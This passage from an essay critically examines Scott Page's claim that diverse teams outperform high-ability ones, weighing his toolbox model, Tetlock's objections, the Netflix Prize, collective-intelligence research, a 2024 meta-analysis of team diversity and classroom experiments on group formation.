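| Mental models | One treats a cow as a sphere to predict how much leather it will yield, the other as a box | Making predictions |

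We can set out the argument as four premises:

1. On complex tasks, a team's result depends on its members' combined tools, not on the sum of their individual scores.
2. The people with the highest scores tend to have the same tools.
3. Members can pass on improvements and recognise them.
4. Differences in identity often bring differences in cognitive tools.

Suppose a test awards one point for each useful tool. Finn has tools a, b, c and d, Grace has a, b and c, and Hugo has e and f.

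| Team | Sum of scores | Different tools | Pairs of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn and Grace | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Finn and Hugo | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| Grace and Hugo | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Grace scores higher than Hugo but adds nothing to a team with Finn, who already has all her tools. Even Grace and Hugo, the two lowest scorers, together have more tools than Finn and Grace.

The pairs matter because people can combine tools. One engineer might suggest splitting a welding job in two, and another might suggest gluing on a piece of trim before the welding. The factory can then try either change or both, so two ideas give it three options. Page sums this up as 1 + 1 = 3. Three ideas give seven options. But many of the combinations will be useless, and someone has to spend time trying them.

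In chopping wood, by contrast, individual outputs add up. If one person fells ten trees an hour and another fells eight, together they fell 18. If tools worked like this, Finn and Grace would be the best pair. According to *Book summary* (2019), Page expects large bonuses only in non-routine mental work. He expects none in routine manual work and no significant ones in routine mental work or non-routine manual work.

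### Choosing for difference or for ability

A supporter of hiring on merit could accept all of this. They could argue that Hugo is the more able candidate for this job, because Hugo has two tools that Finn lacks and Grace has none. On this view, Page has shown only that employers should measure ability by what a person would add to the team.

This is partly a dispute about words, since Page usually means by ability how well someone scores alone, but he is also inconsistent about trade-offs. The Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia had suggested that a university must choose between diversity and excellence. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Page replied that Scalia would be right if the students were going to chop wood, but that on complex problems "There's no trade-off." Yet in the book he says that the best team usually balances individual ability with diversity and is rarely as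 diverse as possible. In 2007 he had also written that organisations should sometimes give up some ability for diversity. There is no trade-off by definition if ability means what a person adds to the team, but if it means an individual score, an employer makes one whenever they pick Hugo over Grace.

Page uses a basketball example to show that a team can take diversity too far. In the 1984 draft, the Portland Trail Blazers passed over Michael Jordan because they already had excellent players in the positions closest to his. They chose Sam Bowie, a centre, instead. Jordan became perhaps the greatest player of all time. Page advises teams to draft a player of Jordan's ability whenever one is available.

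Page has a stronger case when he argues that a ranking of individuals can't be relied on to produce the best team. In his lecture slides, *Diversity Bonuses*, Page (2016) quotes a result by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Maithra Raghu: for some kinds of team task, no test of individuals can produce a nearly optimal team. He takes this to mean that no single test identifies the best team if the problem is hard, which goes further than the words he quotes. Hugo's case shows why a ranking can fail, but it also shows that an employer who knows which tools Finn lacks can test candidates for those.

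Philip Tetlock, who had studied political experts, raised a more basic objection when he reviewed Page's *The Difference* for *Science*. *Diversity Paradoxes* (Tetlock, 2007) discusses Page's example of a search for the car with the best mileage among 1,000. One searcher lines the cars up by weight, another by height and another by wheelbase. Each starts at a random car and keeps moving to a neighbouring one as long as the mileage improves. The searchers get stuck at different cars, so they do better together.

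Tetlock objects that the "best" searcher here just has a lucky starting point. A more able searcher might consider weight, height and wheelbase at once, look beyond the nearest cars, or keep going after reaching a local peak. In the toolbox example, that searcher would have all six tools and need no teammates. Tetlock suspects that the result would look more like the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat 50,000 challengers on the internet. One match is weak evidence, and a crowd of that size is very different from a small team of strong players with different styles. But his point about effort is sound. Mobilising 50,000 people to play almost as well as one grandmaster is a poor use of their time, and a count of tools leaves out the effort of using them.

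### Recognising a good idea

Hugo's tools are useful only if Finn can tell when they have produced something better. Page accepts in his 2007 article that organisations need some way of identifying useful perspectives. Someone trying to improve a car's fuel economy will probably get good ideas by thinking about the weight of its parts, but not by thinking about their colour. Unlike the searchers in the Hong-Page simulation, a hospital or a design firm may wait years to find out whether an idea was good.

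Members must also be willing to speak. Page told Farrell that people contribute fully only if they feel validated and trusted, and that a team that doesn't look for bonuses probably won't produce them. He cites the Challenger disaster as a case where people at NASA did not share what they knew.

Differences can make this sharing harder. Social identity theory holds that people tend to favour those they see as members of their own group, so a mixed team may split into camps that trust each other less. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, in *It's about the process, not the product*, combined 406 results from 38,304 teams to test both sides of the argument. Demographically diverse teams showed more social categorisation, with members sorting each other into "us" and "them". But the researchers did not find support for the idea that these teams shared and discussed information more thoroughly, which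 is how the bonus is supposed to arise. This evidence concerns identity diversity and doesn't settle whether people with different training exchange more information.

Less visible differences can cause friction too. A 2021 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by Triana and colleagues covered differences in personality, values and culture. Greater diversity of this kind had a correlation of 0.14 with team conflict and almost none with performance.

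Some friction in a team may be useful. Page says he thinks less hard and explains less when everyone in the room has his training and looks like him. People who can't count on agreement may have to spell out their assumptions, which lets others check them.

### From identity to useful tools

In the Wharton interview, Page gives four reasons why identity diversity might help a firm:

- People from different groups often know different things.
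- Their presence makes others think differently. Architects with a blind colleague will think about a building in a new way.
- They notice different problems.
- A firm where women or people of colour feel unwelcome recruits from a smaller pool and misses talent.

The last reason is the most secure, because it does not depend on premise 4. A firm that recruits from a larger pool tends to find better people even if everyone thinks alike.

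The others depend on the task. Page writes that identity can shape how people see public policy quite directly, but that the connection is less direct for scientific and technical problems. He also warns against treating broad categories as ways of thinking. An immigrant from Nairobi, a Mississippi sharecropper's grandson and an Illinois dentist's daughter may all tick the box for African American, although their experiences have little in common. If all the African American engineers a company hires went to the same university and took the same summer internship, he says, its employees may look different without thinking differently.

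Tetlock closes his review by asking how much weight universities should give to identity diversity when they hire staff, or to ideological diversity when they hire social scientists. Page's argument can't settle this in general, because it supports whichever differences bring relevant tools. People who use it to defend one kind of diversity need to show that this kind matters for the task, and that a more direct measure, such as training or experience, would not work better.

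### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize is one of Page's favourite examples of a diversity bonus. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe how it worked. Netflix released about 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 18,000 films, and withheld almost three million others for contestants to predict. The company's own system had a typical error of 0.9525 stars, which a team had to reduce by 10 per cent to win.

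By late July 2009, two alliances had passed the mark. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos was a seven-person merger of three leading teams. The Ensemble brought together many more contestants. Page's slides give the results.

| Entry | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Best single model of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 8.4% |
| All that alliance's models combined | 10.06% |
| The Ensemble | 10.06% |
| Average of the two final entries | 10.19% |

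BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted its entry about 20 minutes earlier. No single model came close to the target, and Feuerverger and colleagues conclude that no team could have won without combining many methods. Page calls the average of the two entries the "real winner".

This is good evidence that combining models with different errors can beat the best of them, though it also shows that the gain becomes small once each side has already combined many models. We can estimate from the scores that the two finalists' errors had a correlation of about 0.994, counting any bias as part of the error. Much of this shared error probably came from inconsistency in the viewers' own ratings, which no model could have predicted.

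We can learn much less from the contest about choosing people. The teams that merged had already shown that they were good, although the University of Michigan's *How Diverse Teams Produce Better Outcomes* presents the contest as a success for unrelated teams from different professions around the world. Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, recall that at one stage the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. In the final push, according to Fortune's *box office boffo for brainiacs the netflix prize* (2009), essentially all the other top teams combined against the leader. Nobody compared an alliance of the best teams with one chosen for its variety. The nearest thing to such a comparison was the final, in which The Ensemble, with 23 teams and 30 countries by Page's count, only tied with the seven people from three teams.

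Netflix also made premise 3 true by design. It scored every submission on half of the withheld ratings and published the result, so contestants could see immediately whether adding a model had helped. Combining models avoided the resentment and misunderstanding that can arise when people work together.

The same limits apply to Page's evidence from machine learning. He cites bagging, in which programmers train copies of an algorithm on different samples of data and combine their answers. Its success supports the case for uncorrelated errors, but bagging doesn't involve the persuasion that takes place between colleagues.

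### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Premise 1 implies that members' individual scores should be a poor guide to a team's performance. The best-known evidence for this comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues' *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 192 groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. They summarised this tendency as a collective intelligence factor, or *c*, by analogy with *g*, the general intelligence factor in individuals.

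According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro's *High-performing teams* (2024), the factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the groups' results. Its correlation was only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member, but 0.52 with performance on a further, more complex task.

The 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the leading factor must account for at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the results are unrelated. A correlation of 0.27 between every pair of tasks is enough to raise its share to 42 per cent.

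This is also not mainly evidence for diversity. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, if they shared the talking more equally, and if more of them were women. Page mentions this research when he argues against all-male panels. But the proportion of women doesn't measure gender diversity, since an all-female group has the highest proportion and no gender diversity. The advantage of having more women also seemed to come from their higher average scores at reading emotions. An employer could test individuals for that skill and select for it directly.

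Researchers still disagree about whether *c* is distinct from members' intelligence. Proponents of *c* pooled 22 of their own studies, with 1,356 groups, and found that it accounted for 44 per cent of the variance on average. They left out other researchers' studies, most of which reached different conclusions. In studies by Bates and Gupta, members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

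Rowe, Hattie and Hester's *g versus c* (2021) combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, half the original figure. More than half of those groups came from studies that had not controlled for members' intelligence. In the later study of 29 student groups, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted the results better than one, and that both individual and collective intelligence predicted marks for group assignments. That is too few groups for either result to settle the matter. It seems fairly safe to say that some groups perform better than others across a range of tasks, but not that their members' ability matters little.

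### What studies of working teams find

The largest review of diversity in working teams is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, by Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024). They registered their methods in advance, searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. The table shows the average correlation between each kind of diversity and performance, followed by the range that should contain about 80 per cent of the underlying correlations. The last column converts each average into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming normal distributions.

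| Kind of diversity | What the studies mostly measured | Average correlation | 80% range | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex, age | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Time in the organisation, type of job | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 51.3% |
| All | | 0.024 | −0.17 to 0.22 | 50.8% |

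All three averages are positive and statistically significant, but far below 0.1, the smallest correlation the researchers had decided in advance to count as substantial. A correlation of 0.024 means diversity explains about 0.06 per cent of the variation in performance. The demographic figure may be slightly too high, because significant negative results for demographic diversity were published only about a third as often as the researchers' model predicted.

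"Cognitive diversity" here is only a rough match for Page's idea. People with degrees in different subjects probably have different tools, but people who left education at different ages may differ mainly in how much they know. Diversity in type of job, which Wallrich and colleagues count as job-related, may be closer to what Page means than diversity in level of education. For subject of degree and type of job, the average correlations were positive but well below 0.1.

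The results depended somewhat on the task and the setting:

- **Complexity.** Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive relationship with performance when the task was more complex. Demographic diversity did not.
- **Research and creativity.** The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for others. For measures of creativity and innovation it was 0.056, again compared with 0.020.
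- **National culture.** Correlations were more positive in countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. Cognitive diversity also did better in more individualistic countries.
- **Working arrangements.** How closely members depended on each other and how long the team had existed made no clear difference.

The differences for complexity, research and creativity are in the direction Page's argument predicts, but the correlations remain very small. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether diversity helps more when members feel safe to speak or believe in its value, because too few studies reported these conditions. Nearly half of the data came from management teams, mostly at the top of companies. Researchers usually measure these teams' performance by the company's results, which depend on many other things.

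### Why the average settles so little

Suppose diversity has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in half of all teams and −0.15 in the other half. The average would be 0.025, almost exactly what Wallrich and colleagues found. An average this small therefore doesn't rule out that diversity helps under particular conditions, but it is strong evidence against the claim, often made by companies and consultants, that diverse teams generally perform better.

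Page argues that diversity brings a bonus only when the task is complex, the members are able, their different tools are relevant, and good ideas are recognisable. He wrote in 2007 that his results were "theoretical, not empirical", and he says in the book that his models don't guarantee a bonus in practice. But his claim still needs evidence that the bonus appears when those conditions hold. A wide range of correlations around zero is not enough, because it could arise for many other reasons.

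Wallrich and colleagues attribute about 92 per cent of the variance in the correlations to differences between results from the same sample of teams, and less than 2 per cent to differences between samples. If a team's culture or the complexity of its task were the main reason for the variation, we would expect larger differences between samples. The pattern fits better with the idea that different kinds of diversity matter for different aspects of performance. This is consistent with Page's condition that the tools must be relevant, though the researchers did not measure relevance directly.

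Correlations across existing teams can also hide a real effect of diversity. If managers already give each team about as much diversity as its task needs, the remaining differences in diversity will have little connection with performance. Very low and very high diversity might also both be harmful, and a straight line would miss that pattern. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports tested for a curve, and just one of those properly checked whether the curve changed direction.

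Page also cites research showing that papers and patents by teams attract more citations than those by individuals. According to his slides, teams did better in 167 of 171 scientific fields. This may well show that teamwork helps, but the comparison treats a team of five similar chemists the same as a team drawn from five disciplines. Larger teams can also put in more hours of work and have more colleagues who might cite them.

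### Experiments that control who works together

Random assignment helps to separate the effects of diversity from those of good management. Wallrich and colleagues describe a field experiment in which student teams started real companies. Teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better than less varied ones, whatever their average ability. But few of the studies they reviewed were experiments, and most of those took place in artificial settings.

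Researchers have more control over teams of AI agents than over human teams. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) varied the diversity of AI teams, some with a leader and some without. The effect depended on the task, and equally diverse teams had widely varying results.

Navlekar, Theobald and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment, with 986 students in introductory biology courses at an American university over two semesters, in *Strategically creating maximally heterogeneous lab groups did not improve group performance*. Each teaching assistant taught two laboratory classes. In one, the assistant formed groups of four at random. In the other, software made the groups as mixed as possible in race, sex, previous grades and whether the students' parents had been to university. The groups worked together all semester and wrote a joint report. The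 method of forming groups had no detectable effect on marks for the report or the laboratory course.

The study compared deliberately mixed groups with random ones, many of which were already diverse. In the autumn, 14 of the 107 random groups were all male, while none of the 108 deliberately mixed groups were. The students were also beginners on the same course, so they may have had few different tools relevant to the experiments. The result is a good reason not to expect better marks from maximising diversity in such classes, but it is only a weak test of Page's claim about complex work.

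*Optimizing anatomy dissection teams using the Yukari method* reports a different result. In one anatomy class with randomly formed teams, students did better in teams that mixed men and women, or regular and transfer students, than in more uniform teams. However, the course's rules generally put either two women or none in each team, so the single-sex teams were probably all male. If the women would have earned higher marks in any team, the mixed teams would have done better even without a bonus from diversity.

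Neither classroom study compared a team of the highest scorers with a team chosen for its complementary tools. That comparison would require testing people individually, forming some teams from the top of the ranking and others like Finn and Hugo, and giving both kinds of team a problem that nobody could solve alone.
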